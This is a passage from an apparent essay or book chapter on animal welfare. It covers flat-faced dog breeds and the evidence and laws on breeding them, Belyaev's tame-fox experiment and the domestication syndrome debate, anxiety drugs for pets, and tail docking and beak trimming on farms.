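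Later work has found the ratio less useful. *Conformational risk factors of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome* (Liu and colleagues, 2017) compared dogs within each of three breeds, pugs, French bulldogs and English bulldogs, and found only a weak association between the ratio and the syndrome, in one breed. *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS* (Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 898 dogs of 14 other breeds. The researchers listened to each dog's throat before and after a three-minute run and graded the dog from 0 (no abnormal noise) to 3 (distress or inability to exercise). The ratio explained about 16% of the variation in whether dogs had any abnormal noise. In a model that also included weight and nostrils, an increase of 0.1 in the ratio lowered the odds of abnormal noise by only about two-fifths.

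The King Charles spaniel fits the link between low ratios and noisy breathing least well. Its average ratio was 0.05, yet 40% of the dogs breathed without any noise, compared with 11% of Pekingese, another extremely flat-faced breed.

These findings are compatible with a short skull being the main cause. When nearly every dog in a breed has an extremely short muzzle, differences in muzzle length are too small to explain which dogs get ill, just as height explains little about which professional basketball players succeed. Measuring muzzles is therefore more useful for comparing a pug with a beagle than for telling which of two pugs is healthier.

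### What the health records show

VetCompass, a research program at the Royal Veterinary College in London, collects anonymized records from British veterinary practices. *Health of Pug dogs in the UK* (O'Neill, Sahota and colleagues, 2022) used its 2016 records to compare 4,308 pugs with 21,835 other dogs. Vets had diagnosed the breathing disorder BOAS in 6.6% of the pugs and 0.1% of the other dogs, and ulcers on the surface of the eye in 6.8% of the pugs and 0.7% of the others. Pugs had higher odds of 23 of the 40 disorders compared and lower odds of seven, including heart murmurs, wounds and aggression. The team concluded that the pug can no longer be considered a typical dog in terms of health. English bulldogs had higher odds of 24 of 43 disorders and lower odds of six. Infected skin folds affected 6.7% of them, compared with 0.2% of other dogs.

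The gap looks much smaller in the share of dogs with any disorder at all (73% of pugs and 66% of other dogs), but that measure gives overgrown nails the same weight as a blocked airway. The pugs were also about two years younger on average, so they should have been healthier.

Published figures for BOAS in pugs differ widely. The practice records put it at about one pug in fifteen. In the 2016 study that Tomlinson and colleagues use for comparison, only 7% of pugs, 10% of French bulldogs and 11% of English bulldogs were grade 0, which suggests that about nine in ten dogs of these breeds have some obstruction. The low figure counts only dogs whose owner or vet noticed a problem and had it recorded. The high figure includes grade 1 dogs, which show no sign of illness and whose breathing noise a vet can hear only with a stethoscope. The share of dogs that BOAS makes miserable lies between the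 two.

For *Great expectations, inconvenient truths, and the paradoxes of the dog-owner relationship*, Packer, O'Neill and colleagues (2019) surveyed 2,168 owners online about their dogs' veterinary histories. The responses give an idea of how the three breeds differ.

| Reported by owners | Pug | French bulldog | English bulldog |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOAS diagnosis | 10% | 14% | 11% |
| Corneal ulcer | 23% | 8% | 15% |
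| Infected skin folds | 10% | 14% | 22% |
| Disc disease in the spine | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| Eyelid surgery | 5% | 2% | 18% |
| Caesarean (females that had litters) | 15% | 43% | 43% |

The team found the owners through breed groups on social media, and people with sick dogs may have been more likely to answer. On the other hand, half the dogs were about two years old or younger, so many of their illnesses were still to come.

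Lifespan is harder to establish than illness. Packer and colleagues cite a median of 8.6 years for very flat-faced dogs and 12.7 years for other dogs. *Why do people buy dogs with potential welfare problems* (Sandøe, Kondrup and colleagues, 2017) cites figures from the Swedish insurer Agria that put the median age at death at 2.5 years for male French bulldogs and 3.8 for females, compared with about seven for all breeds.

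Much of that difference comes from the breed's sudden popularity. If nobody had owned a French bulldog until three years ago, any that had died would have been under three, however healthy the breed was. In the same insurance data, Chihuahuas, another fashionable breed, died at about four even though their death rate was below average. The French bulldog's death rate was 1.2 times the average, which is bad for such a young population but does not suggest that most of them die as puppies.

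Pugs have also become more fashionable. *Demography and health of Pugs under primary veterinary care in England* (O'Neill, Darwent and colleagues, 2016) reports that they rose from under 1% of British puppies before 2008 to 2.8% in 2013. Some of the four-year gap in the first comparison may therefore be an artifact of this rise in popularity too. A fair estimate needs the death rate at each age for each breed.

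### Why people who love these dogs buy them again

The ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that certain features of a baby's face, such as a large forehead, big low-set eyes and bulging cheeks, make adults want to look after it. Experiments have since found that people rate cats, dogs and teddy bears as more attractive when they have these features. Pugs and French bulldogs keep them all their lives.

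Sandøe and colleagues tried to find out how this appeal affects buyers. They drew owners at random from Denmark's compulsory dog register, which avoids the main weakness of online surveys, and 846 gave usable answers. The owners had French bulldogs, Chihuahuas, cavalier King Charles spaniels or cairn terriers, a fairly healthy small breed without an extreme shape. They rated how much different factors had influenced their choice on a scale from 1 to 5. French bulldog owners gave distinctive appearance 4.0, and cairn owners gave it 3.8. For the breed's attributes, including its health, the scores were 3.9 and 4.1. French bulldog owners cared less about health, but the difference is small, and people tend to remember their motives as better than they were.

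French bulldog owners were also the keenest to get the same breed again. About 29% said they definitely would, compared with 20% of cairn owners. Illness put some of them off. The predicted share fell from 31% among owners whose dog had no frequent problems to about 20% with one problem and 12% with two. But 62% reported no frequent problems, either because their dogs had none or because they didn't recognize them, so most owners had no such reason to be put off.

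Among owners of Chihuahuas and cavaliers, those whose dogs had more problems were more attached to them. Sandøe and colleagues suggest that looking after an animal makes people love it more, though owners who love their dogs more may simply notice more of their problems.

Two surveys examined how much owners notice. The earlier one, *Do dog owners perceive the clinical signs related to conformational inherited disorders* (Packer, Hendricks and Burn, 2012), questioned the owners of 285 dogs at a referral hospital. It asked how often each dog struggled to breathe and how noisy its breathing was at rest, on walks, during exercise and asleep, and scored the answers out of 40. It then asked whether the dog had a breathing problem. Thirty-one dogs had BOAS, with a typical score of 20. For 58% of those dogs, the owner said there was no breathing problem. Owners often explained the signs as normal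 for the breed.

The 2019 survey found a similar pattern among far more owners. On the detailed questions, 39% of the dogs scored 8 or more, the level associated with a real obstruction, but only 18% of owners said their dog had a breathing problem and 3% reported a problem with sleep. Some owners may have thought it was sweet when their dog dozed upright with a toy in its mouth, and not recognized it as a sign of a sleep problem.

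About 71% of owners said their dog was in very good health or the best health possible. When asked to compare it with the rest of its breed, 63% called it healthier than average and 7% less healthy. It is hard to believe that only one owner in fourteen had a dog in worse than average health when two in five described signs of a blocked airway. The 63% figure could be accurate, because a few very sick dogs can drag the average down and young dogs are likely to be healthier than old ones.

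The breathing scores came from the owners, who had noticed the snoring, the gasping and the stops on walks, and reported them when asked about each one. But they judged these signs by the wrong standard. An owner who compares her pug with other pugs will find it normal, because most of the others are struggling too. This fits Kunda's finding about motivated reasoning, that people accept the facts they cannot deny and adjust the comparison instead. Loving a dog doesn't prevent this mistake. These owners scored very high on emotional closeness, and one in five had paid for surgery on a problem linked to the dog's shape.

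We can't tell from the surveys exactly how common this is, since the first included only 31 affected dogs and the second used volunteers. Owners did notice the signs, since they were more likely to admit a problem as the signs got worse. The risk is that they wait to see a vet until the dog's larynx has begun to collapse.

In *Why Are You Keeping a Brachycephalic Dog?*, a set of interviews published in 2026, owners often said they had chosen their dogs despite knowing that the dogs had unhealthy features. One had researched the subject online but "really wanted a dog like this," so better information would do little to change that owner's mind.

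### Repairing the dog or changing the breed

Surgeons can open a blocked airway by widening the nostrils, trimming the soft palate, removing tissue that has bulged into the larynx or, less often, cutting back the turbinates with a laser. In the 2019 survey, surgeons had widened the nostrils of 8% of the dogs and shortened the palates of 8%. For a dog that can't breathe properly, this surgery is plainly therapeutic. Many dogs improve, but Packer and colleagues note in their 2015 study that many still aren't normal afterwards and may remain less active than other dogs.

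Surgery also doesn't change the genes a dog passes on. Widened nostrils make a dog look healthier, but its puppies will still inherit narrow ones. The UK Kennel Club therefore relies on vets to report operations that change a dog's shape. Since 2012 it has also refused to register puppies born by caesarean if their mother has already had two caesareans.

Breeders can instead choose healthier parents from within the breed. The Kennel Club and the University of Cambridge run a scheme that uses the exercise test to grade breathing in pugs and the two bulldog breeds, so that breeders can avoid breeding from badly affected dogs. Many breeders prefer this to a limit on muzzle length, which would exclude dogs that breathe perfectly well, and the evidence from King Charles spaniels supports them.

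In Tomlinson and colleagues' study, the odds of BOAS rose by about 8% with each year of age, so a dog can pass the test at two, have several litters and develop BOAS at six. The test also doesn't cover eye problems, skin problems or difficulty giving birth.

Selection works only if the breed still has enough healthy dogs to choose from. Even the longest-nosed Japanese chin in the 2015 study had a ratio of 0.13 and a predicted risk of 83%. If breeders used only the 7% of pugs that were grade 0, they would lose most of the breed's remaining genetic variety and might make other inherited diseases more common.

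Outcrossing, or mating with another breed, avoids this problem by bringing in longer muzzles and new genes together. Some breeders already produce "retropugs," which have longer noses, often by crossing pugs with other breeds. One owner in the 2026 interviews thought them "somehow cool too," though her tone suggests that the wish for one came from her partner, who was upset by their last dog's breathing.

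Outcrossing is also the remedy that pedigree breeders tend to resist most. They object that the puppies are no longer pugs, that a cross can bring in new diseases, and that it undoes generations of careful work. The risk of disease is a reason for health tests and a planned program. The objection that the puppies are no longer pugs is weaker than it sounds. Bulldogs changed shape dramatically in about ten years, so the breed that breeders want to preserve is itself the result of a fashion. A dog also has no interest in matching its breed standard, although its breeder does. The bulldog's face is still described as "extremely short" in the American Kennel Club's standard, but as "relatively short" in the current British one.

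### A Dutch ruler and a Norwegian lawsuit

Since 2014, Dutch law has prohibited breeding pets in ways that harm the welfare of the parents or their young. The law was too vague to enforce until 2019, when the government published criteria for short-muzzled dogs. These cover breathing noise, nostrils, eyes and skin folds, but the best-known criterion is the craniofacial ratio. Dogs with a ratio below 0.3 may not be bred. Ratios from 0.3 to 0.5 are in an intermediate band, and the aim is to reach 0.5.

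These limits follow the risk curve closely. At 0.3 the predicted risk is about 8%, and at 0.5 Packer and colleagues found no cases. But the longest-nosed pug in their hospital sample measured 0.21, so for pugs the rule nearly bans breeding within the breed. In 2020 the Dutch Kennel Club stopped issuing ordinary pedigrees for litters of a dozen flat-faced breeds whose parents failed the criteria.

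Breeders object that such rules punish the people who test their dogs and leave the trade to those who don't. They seem to have a point. Only about 20% of the French bulldogs on the Danish register had a kennel club pedigree, so a rule that covered only pedigree breeders would miss about four in five. Sandøe and colleagues also report legal and illegal imports of fashionable breeds from Eastern Europe. These gaps are a reason to apply the limits to every seller and check imports, rather than to have no limits. The Dutch rule's success is also hard to judge, because a fall in registered puppies could mean either fewer flat-faced dogs or more without papers.

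Section 25 of Norway's Animal Welfare Act, the same law that restricts neutering, requires breeding to promote traits that give robust animals with good function and health. An animal protection charity sued the Norwegian Kennel Club, breed clubs and individual breeders over the breeding of English bulldogs and cavalier King Charles spaniels. In January 2022 the Oslo District Court ruled that breeding either of them broke the law, but it allowed serious, scientifically based crossing with other breeds.

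O'Neill and colleagues' bulldog study, published that June, lists Norway among the countries that had banned bulldog breeding. In November, the appeal court upheld the decision on cavaliers but reversed the one on bulldogs. The Supreme Court confirmed in October 2023 that breeding cavaliers was unlawful.

The court ruled against breeding cavaliers but not bulldogs, even though cavaliers have much longer muzzles and only one of the 26 in the 2015 hospital sample had BOAS. Cavaliers' main problems are internal: according to Sandøe and colleagues, they are more than ten times as likely as the average dog to die of heart failure, and many have syringomyelia, in which pockets of fluid form in the spinal cord. The whole breed descends from very few dogs, and these diseases are widespread in every population. Even a careful cavalier breeder therefore has few healthy dogs to select from, whereas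 a bulldog breeder can look for the minority that breathe well. That difference matters more to a court deciding whether breeding can produce healthy animals than which dog looks less healthy.

### Article 8 of the EU regulation

The EU's 2026 regulation on dogs and cats, which also restricts docking and cropping, addresses extreme breeding in Article 8. According to the news site EUbusiness, breeders must not breed from dogs and cats with extreme traits if there is a high risk that the traits will harm the animals or their offspring. They must also stop breeding from a female that has had two caesareans. Shows, where the bulldog's problem began, may not admit animals with extreme traits. The Federation of Veterinarians of Europe's brochure *European law on the welfare of dogs and cats and their traceability* adds that dogs aged eight or older need a vet's clearance to breed.

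The article does not define how flat a dog's face can be. The European Commission must do that by June 30, 2030, through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it writes under powers the main law gives it. The Commission first has to ask EFSA for scientific advice on which traits are excessive. Under the timetable Gavinelli presented, EFSA would start on body shape in 2026 and on harmful genes later, and a second set of breeding rules is planned for 2036.

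EFSA will have to address the dispute over whether to screen breeding dogs by muzzle length or by an exercise test. A limit on muzzle length is cheap to check, hard to argue with and can be applied before a dog falls ill, but it excludes some dogs that breathe well. An exercise test is fairer to the individual dog but needs trained vets, repeat visits and honest owners. The evidence favors using both, with a minimum muzzle ratio to stop the most extreme matings and an exercise test for the dogs above it. For breeds in which almost no dog could pass, the rules would also have to allow outcrossing, or they would end the breed. Some people would accept that outcome, but breeders would reply that the dogs owe their existence to the way they were bred, as farmers also argue about their animals.

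Until the delegated acts are adopted, breeders and inspectors have only the general wording, and "high risk" is vague enough that a breeder who thinks her dogs are normal can decide it doesn't apply to them. The Dutch limit can stay in force meanwhile, since the regulation allows stricter national rules.

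## Breeding and medicating for a manageable temperament

Breeders can select animals for temperament as well as shape. The best-known study of this began in 1959 in Novosibirsk, Siberia, where the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to breed silver foxes that were friendly to people. Fur farmers kept these foxes, a dark form of the red fox, in cages. Belyaev suspected that breeding for tameness alone would also produce the patchy coats, floppy ears and curly tails found in many domestic animals. After he died in 1985, his colleague Lyudmila Trut continued the experiment.

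### Breeding the friendliest foxes

Belyaev started with 30 male foxes and 100 vixens, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, explains that the team did not train the foxes and allowed them only brief, timed contact with people, so that any tameness would come from genes rather than experience.

When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it, once in a cage and once in an enclosure where it could go to other pups instead. The team repeated the test every month until the pup was six or seven months old, then graded it. Class III foxes fled or bit when handled. Class II foxes put up with handling but showed no friendliness, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. By the sixth generation, some pups were so eager for human company that they whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do, and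 the team added a higher class for them, the "domesticated elite."

The experimenters typically allowed no more than 4% or 5% of male foxes and about 20% of females to breed. Elite foxes made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70% to 80% of the population after 30 to 35 generations.

The team also cross-fostered pups and moved embryos between tame and less tame mothers, and estimated that genes explained about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people. A standard formula in animal breeding shows what this means for selection:

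change per generation = heritability × (average score of the breeding animals − average score of all animals)

If the foxes chosen for breeding score 10 points above average on a tameness scale, and all of that 35% passes directly from parent to pup, the next generation should score about 3.5 points higher. Because breeders choose so few foxes, the parents can be far above average, and the gains add up quickly.

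The foxes' bodies changed too. Farm fox pups usually begin to fear unfamiliar things at about six weeks, but the selected pups began at nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to get used to people. After 12 generations, their resting levels of corticosteroids, hormones that help the body respond to stress, were slightly more than half those of a control group. After 28 to 30 generations, they had halved again. The selected foxes' brains also contained more serotonin, a chemical messenger thought to restrain aggression.

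Two later experiments compared tame foxes with unselected ones and with a line bred for aggression. Gulevich, Shikhevich and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of selection for behavior on the blood glucose level in foxes*, shut eight females from each line in a carrier for ten minutes. Cortisol, the main corticosteroid in foxes, rose sharply in the aggressive and unselected foxes but did not change in the tame ones. The tame foxes also had lower levels beforehand. *The expression profile of genes associated with behavior, stress, and adult neurogenesis* reports an experiment with 11 foxes per group. Stress raised cortisol in the tame foxes too, but less than in the others, and their resting level was no lower than that of unselected foxes. The evidence for a weaker stress response is therefore more consistent than the evidence for a lower resting level.

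The foxes' appearance began to change in the eighth to tenth generations with white patches, followed by floppy ears and curled tails. Some foxes had shorter legs or misaligned jaws after 15 to 20 generations. Most of these traits stayed rare, affecting between a few foxes in 100 and a few in 10,000.

### Were the foxes already tame?

According to Trut's own article, the foxes Belyaev started with came from fur farms and were already tamer than wild foxes. Popular accounts often say instead that he turned wild foxes into something like dogs within ten generations. In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) argue that the founders' background matters much more than people had realized.

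Lord and colleagues trace the experiment's founding foxes to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farmers began breeding foxes in the late nineteenth century. They found no record that these farmers deliberately bred for friendliness, but experts at the time linked docility to having more young, and photographs from 1922 show foxes feeding calmly beside a farmer. The farmers deliberately bred for white markings, and some of their foxes had floppy ears. In 1928 a fur-trade promoter supplied 65 pairs to start a fox industry in Russia. Mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to young, showed Canadian ancestry in all 24 of the experiment's foxes that researchers tested.

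If white patches and floppy ears were present before selection for tameness began, selection cannot have created them, though it could have made them more common. Lord and colleagues compared how often these traits occurred in selected and unselected foxes.

| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
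| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The first two differences are large, but small breeding populations can diverge by chance. Belyaev's theory predicts that the tamest foxes within the selected line would also be the most likely to have white patches, but nobody had shown this. A curled tail may not be a separate trait, since foxes raise their tails when excited and these foxes were excited to see people.

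None of this casts much doubt on the change in behavior. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, a genetic study of the foxes, also concludes that the rapid early response to selection came from variation already present in the founders. Belyaev showed how fast strict selection can concentrate friendliness in a captive population, which is a smaller claim than saying he repeated the domestication of the dog.

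The dispute over appearance is about the "domestication syndrome," the idea that domestic mammals share a set of traits because they all descend from animals selected for tameness. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (Gleeson and Wilson, 2023) summarizes the replies to Lord and colleagues. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder objected that finding the syndrome in the founding foxes cannot show that it does not exist. That is correct, but it does not support the claim that the experiment produced the syndrome. In *Defining the domestication syndrome*, Wright and colleagues accepted some of the criticism of the experiment but thought the criteria too strict. They defended a small core of shared traits and agreed that there was little evidence of a single genetic cause.

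Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that tameness is the only trait domesticated animals clearly share, and that they share it because people would not call an animal domesticated without it. Comparisons of other traits often use the wrong wild relative. For example, researchers had compared the brains of domestic horses with those of Przewalski's horses, which turned out to descend from domestic horses.

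The most popular explanation for domestication syndrome involves the neural crest, a group of cells in the early embryo that move through the body and form pigment cells, parts of the face and part of the adrenal glands. In 2014 Wilkins and colleagues proposed that selecting for tameness favors animals with fewer or slower-moving neural crest cells. These animals would be calmer because their adrenal glands would be smaller or less active, but the shortage of cells would also leave white patches and change the shape of the face and ears.

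The neural crest theory is elegant, but the evidence for it is weak. Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021) point out in *The neural crest cell hypothesis* that many of the traits it is meant to explain, including floppy ears, are not found in all domestic animals. Traits can also change together without a common cause, because genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. In crosses between wild and domestic chickens, several traits at first seemed to share genes, but more generations of breeding separated the traits. Geneticists have found signs of selection near neural crest genes in several species, but those genes also have many other functions in the body.

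Gleeson and Wilson think the syndrome is real but has a different origin. In captivity, males compete less for mates, females no longer choose males freely, and food, predators and stress on mothers all change. Similar pressures could produce similar animals without any shared genetic mechanism. The neural crest explanation remains a hypothesis, and a keeper who breeds for a calm animal can't be sure whether the rest of its body will change too.

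### What a tame fox gains and loses

The tame fox benefits mainly by being less afraid. A farmed fox sees people every day, when they feed it, clean its cage and handle it. If each visit frightens it, it spends a large part of its life afraid. A fox that runs to the front of the cage instead is better off in that respect. Its behavior suggests that it is less afraid, and the hormone measurements support this.

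Fear of people also protects a fox by keeping it away from traps, guns and roads. Several tame foxes escaped from the Novosibirsk farm over the years, and all came back. Trut thought they probably could not have survived in the wild. Losing this fear does little harm to a fox that will never leave captivity, but it makes the fox more dependent on its keeper.

The tame foxes may also want more human contact than most of them get. Elite foxes whimper for attention from people and snarl at each other over it, yet most lived in cages and had only short, timed meetings with people. The few raised as house pets were devoted and good-tempered, according to Trut. In the others, selection may have replaced a fear of people with a longing for them. Nobody seems to have measured how much the lack of contact bothers them.

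Tameness does not remove an animal's other needs. According to *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a 2025 scientific opinion on fur farming, domestication mostly changes how easily behaviors are triggered and leaves the species' basic behaviors in place. Researchers who bred red junglefowl, the ancestor of the chicken, for less fear of humans got calmer birds that still wanted to perch and dust-bathe. A fox bred the same way may no longer fear people but still dislike being caged.

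The keeper's gain is easier to see. Calm foxes are safer to handle, and they suffer less from the captive stress that hurts breeding. By the late 1990s the institute was short of money and had sold some of its foxes to Scandinavian fur breeders. Trut says animal-rights groups had been pressing these breeders to develop animals that do not suffer stress in captivity. Breeders could meet that demand with calmer foxes, without improving the cages. Yet the Canadian farmers had first got foxes to breed reliably by giving them more space and hollow logs for dens.

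### Whether contentment counts as evidence

A fur farmer with tame foxes could argue that they seem happy, so breeding them for tameness was good for them. If they are happy, that matters. Calm and pleasure that come from selective breeding are still real, whatever the foxes' ancestors went through.

Tail-wagging is much weaker evidence that a farmer treats his foxes well if he has bred them to do it. A sign supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose two fur farmers, one with large, interesting enclosures and one with bare wire cages, both breed only from foxes that wag their tails at them. After thirty generations, nearly every fox on both farms will wag its tail, so a visitor could not use the wagging to tell which farm was which.

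Stress hormones are better evidence, since the Novosibirsk team chose breeding animals by behavior and not by blood tests. But selection may have changed the hormonal response as well as the fear, and a fox with less active adrenal glands could release little cortisol even when it is distressed. Low cortisol in a fox that also approaches people, eats in front of them and recovers quickly from a scare is good evidence that it is less afraid of people, but poor evidence that it isn't suffering in other ways.

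The contented foxes are the ones the breeders kept, so an account of how well they live leaves out the foxes that bit the glove. The experiment had used about 45,000 foxes by 1999, and for years it covered most of its costs by selling the pelts of those it culled. Most foxes on fur farms are killed for their pelts anyway, so the experiment had more effect on which foxes died young than on how many did.

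It is hard to say which fox benefited from the selection, because the tame foxes were born that way, and without the breeding program other foxes would have existed instead. It is more useful to compare the lives a keeper could have brought about, including those of equally tame foxes in better enclosures. To learn whether the cage is good enough, the keeper needs signs that nobody has bred for, such as how hard a fox will work to reach a place where it can dig, or how often it paces.

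### Drugs for frightened pets

A drug changes the temperament of one living animal, so researchers can compare its behavior before and after treatment. Veterinarians prescribe psychiatric drugs for behavior problems in pets, including fear of fireworks, urine spraying in cats, and distress in dogs when their owners go out.

Dogs with separation distress may howl, soil the floor, or injure themselves trying to get through a door. A common treatment is fluoxetine, sold for people as Prozac. It slows the removal of serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells and takes weeks to reach full effect.

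Simpson, Landsberg and colleagues (2007) tested fluoxetine in *Effects of Reconcile (Fluoxetine) Chewable Tablets Plus Behavior Management for Canine Separation Anxiety*. They randomly assigned more than 200 pet dogs to the drug or a placebo once a day for eight weeks. Neither the owners nor the veterinarians knew which dogs were getting the drug, and owners in both groups followed a training plan. By the end, 72% of the dogs on fluoxetine had improved, compared with 50% of those on the placebo.

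About 22 more dogs in every 100 therefore improved on the drug than on the placebo, which means treating four or five dogs for each extra success (1 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 4.5). Of the 50% that improved on the placebo, some did so because of the training, some would have improved anyway, and some probably seemed better because their owners hoped for progress. The trial had no group that got neither pills nor training, so it can't separate these effects. Its results do show that an owner whose dog improves on fluoxetine should not assume that the drug was the cause.

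The American product label for fluoxetine combines two field trials and reports that about a third of dogs on the drug became calm, lethargic or depressed, compared with about a tenth on the placebo. This side effect is hard to interpret because the label counts all three as one category. An owner may be equally pleased with a calm dog and a depressed one, since neither is destructive, but the two outcomes are very different for the dog.

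Newer drugs act faster and suit fears that come and go. Dexmedetomidine, which owners give as a gel inside the dog's lip or cheek, reduces the release of norepinephrine, a chemical that drives the body's alarm response. In *Dexmedetomidine Oromucosal Gel for Noise-Associated Acute Anxiety and Fear in Dogs*, Korpivaara, Laapas and colleagues (2017) tested it on dogs afraid of New Year's fireworks. Owners rated the effect good or excellent for 72% of the dogs given the drug and 37% of those given a placebo. The European Union has since approved a related drug, tasipimidine, for dogs frightened by noise or by their owner's departure, and pregabalin for cats anxious about travel and vet visits.

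### Relieving fear or only quieting the animal

For many years, veterinarians gave dogs the sedative acepromazine before fireworks or thunderstorms. It makes a dog move and react less, so the dog lies still and the evening is peaceful. But acepromazine does little for anxiety, and veterinary behavior specialists now generally advise against using it alone to treat fear. A dog on it may be as frightened as before and less able to hide or seek comfort. Like debarking a dog that panics when left alone, the drug can hide the fear from the owner.

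Sedation can keep a terrified dog from jumping through a window, and a single dose may make a painful examination safer for everyone. Some drugs that relieve fear also cause drowsiness, especially at first. Sedation becomes a problem when a keeper takes an animal's stillness as proof that its fear has gone.

A veterinarian can check whether a drug has eased a dog's distress by looking at more than the behavior that annoyed the owner. For separation distress, a video of the dog alone is much more useful than a report that the neighbors have stopped complaining. A dog whose fear has eased should pant, drool and pace less, and may eat a treat it used to ignore. It should also still play, greet people and learn at other times. If it stops howling but stands trembling by the door, the drug has reduced the noise more than the fear. If it sleeps all day and loses interest in its food and toys, the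 dose may be too high or the drug may be wrong for it.

Researchers have also tried to measure mood more directly. In *Dogs with Separation-Related Problems Show a "Less Pessimistic" Cognitive Bias*, Karagiannis, Burman and Mills (2015) taught dogs that a bowl in one place held food and a bowl in another place was empty. They then put the bowl somewhere in between. The faster a dog runs to it, the more it seems to expect food. Dogs with separation problems were slower than other dogs at first, but after several weeks of fluoxetine and training they behaved much like the others. Sedation alone would be unlikely to make them run faster. But the study was very small and had no placebo group, so the training may explain some of the change.

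The cause of the behavior matters as much as the drug's effect. Some dogs panic after ten minutes alone in a comfortable home, and medication can calm them enough to learn that their owner will return. For these dogs the drug is therapeutic, even though the owner benefits too. A healthy young dog shut in an apartment for ten hours a day may howl because it is bored and lonely. Giving it fluoxetine to avoid hiring a dog walker is a convenience alteration, although a reversible one. Many cases fall between these two, such as a frightened dog that is also left alone too long. The veterinarian can prescribe the drug while asking the owner to change the dog's day, then reduce the dose slowly once the dog is coping. If the owner refuses every change except the pill, the pill is probably for the owner's convenience.

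## Fitting farm animals to their housing: docked pigs and the blind hens debate

Like the owner of a lonely dog, a pig farmer can change the animals or change how they spend the day. But the farmer may have thousands of animals, and changing a barn costs far more than changing a dog's routine. Farmers have mostly changed the animals, by cutting tails, beaks and horns. Since the 1980s, scientists and philosophers have also discussed removing a farm animal's sight or its capacity to suffer.

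### Why pigs bite tails

Pigs explore with their snouts. Pig Progress' *How can enrichment help to reduce tail docking?* describes exploring as a strong behavioral need that takes up most of a pig's active time under natural conditions. Many modern pens have bare, slatted floors with nothing to dig in, so pigs chew whatever is available, including each other's tails. Once a tail bleeds, other pigs often join in, and the wound can become infected. *Behavioural differences between weaner pigs with intact and docked tails* lists a lack of rooting material and too little space at the feeder as the main causes of biting. Breeding, sex, crowding and diet can also contribute.

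To prevent tail biting, farmers cut off part of the tail in a piglet's first days, usually with pliers or a hot blade and without anesthetic. A short tail is harder to grip. The stump may also be more sensitive, so that a docked pig moves away sooner, but researchers have not settled how much this matters. Unlike most people who dock dogs, pig farmers are responding to an injury that is common and serious in the housing they use.

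*Effect of pen design on tail biting in finishing pigs* describes tail docking as a painful mutilation and notes that the EU does not allow farmers to do it routinely. Before docking, a farmer must have evidence of injuries and try other measures, such as better housing or fewer pigs per pen. Farmers in most member states still dock most of their pigs.

### Docking, straw and space compared

Larsen, Andersen and Pedersen (2017) compared docking with providing straw or more space in *Which is the most preventive measure against tail damage in finisher pigs*. They randomly assigned 112 pens, holding 1,624 pigs, to docked or intact tails, to 150 grams of straw per pig per day or none, and to 11 or 18 pigs in a pen of about the same size. They checked every tail three times a week. As soon as one pig in a pen had a bleeding tail, they recorded the pen as damaged and removed it from the study.

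The results are hazard ratios. A pen's hazard is its risk, at any given moment, of having its first bleeding tail. A ratio of 2 means one kind of pen has twice the risk of another.

| Comparison | Hazard ratio | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Intact tails against docked tails | 4.32 | Very unlikely |
| No straw against straw | 2.22 | Unlikely |
| 18 pigs against 11 pigs | 1.67 | Possibly |
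| Straw and space together against docking alone | 1.58 | Easily |

Docking had the largest effect, but the evidence that it had a larger effect than straw is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract gives the probability of so large a difference arising by chance as less than 0.1%. In a correction, Larsen, Andersen and Pedersen (2018) changed this to about 9%, which is too high to rule out chance by the usual standard.

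The result for space is harder to interpret, because a pen counted as damaged if any of its pigs was bleeding. If every pig ran the same risk however much room it had, a pen of 18 would still have 18 ÷ 11 ≈ 1.64 times the hazard of a pen of 11, which is almost exactly the ratio in the table. So the extra room may have done very little for each pig.

Larsen and colleagues concluded that straw and space together gave a similar hazard to docking alone. They found no clear difference, but the hazard ratio of 1.58 is not small and presumably favors docking. A larger experiment might well have confirmed a difference.

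If the only aim is to prevent bleeding tails, few methods work better than docking. But in the experiment, a docked pig on a bare floor counted as a success even though it still had nothing to root in. Straw reduces biting by giving pigs something else to do. In Swedish research, Torun Wallgren found that more straw led to fewer tail wounds, more rooting in straw and less chewing of the pen.

Wallgren also found that a pig's tail posture at feeding time, hanging or curled, correctly identified 78% of the pigs with tail wounds. A farmer can therefore use the posture of an intact tail to spot wounds, and docking leaves less tail to judge by.

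Farmers in Sweden and Finland do not dock their pigs' tails. According to Pig Progress, they give a 90-kilogram pig about 0.9 square meters of space and 30 to 50 grams of straw a day, less of both than in Larsen's best pens. Wallgren concluded that farmers elsewhere in the EU should be able to manage without docking too.

Their barns may make it difficult to use much straw. Straw can block the channels that carry manure away under a slatted floor, and in a Swedish survey the farms that used a lot of it were mainly those with scrapers in the channels. A farmer without scrapers may be right that he can't use much. Docking may be the best thing for a pig in that barn, but somebody chose the floor earlier to save money or labor.

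### Trimmed beaks and castrated piglets

Laying hens peck out each other's feathers and sometimes kill and eat one another. To limit the damage, farmers or hatcheries remove the tip of the beak with a hot blade or an infrared beam, usually when the chick is very young. The beak has many nerves, and a hen uses it to feel, forage and preen. Trimming can cause lasting pain, especially in older birds. Sweden, Norway and Finland ban it.

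A campaigner's article, *Should Farm Animals Be Genetically Modified*, quotes a 1981 defense by the poultry researcher James V. Craig, who objected to the "emotion-laden word 'mutilation'" and argued that such practices can greatly benefit "the welfare of the group." He had a point, because each hen loses part of her beak but is safer when the others have lost part of theirs. But he took the housing as given, and hens in battery cages had little to peck except each other.

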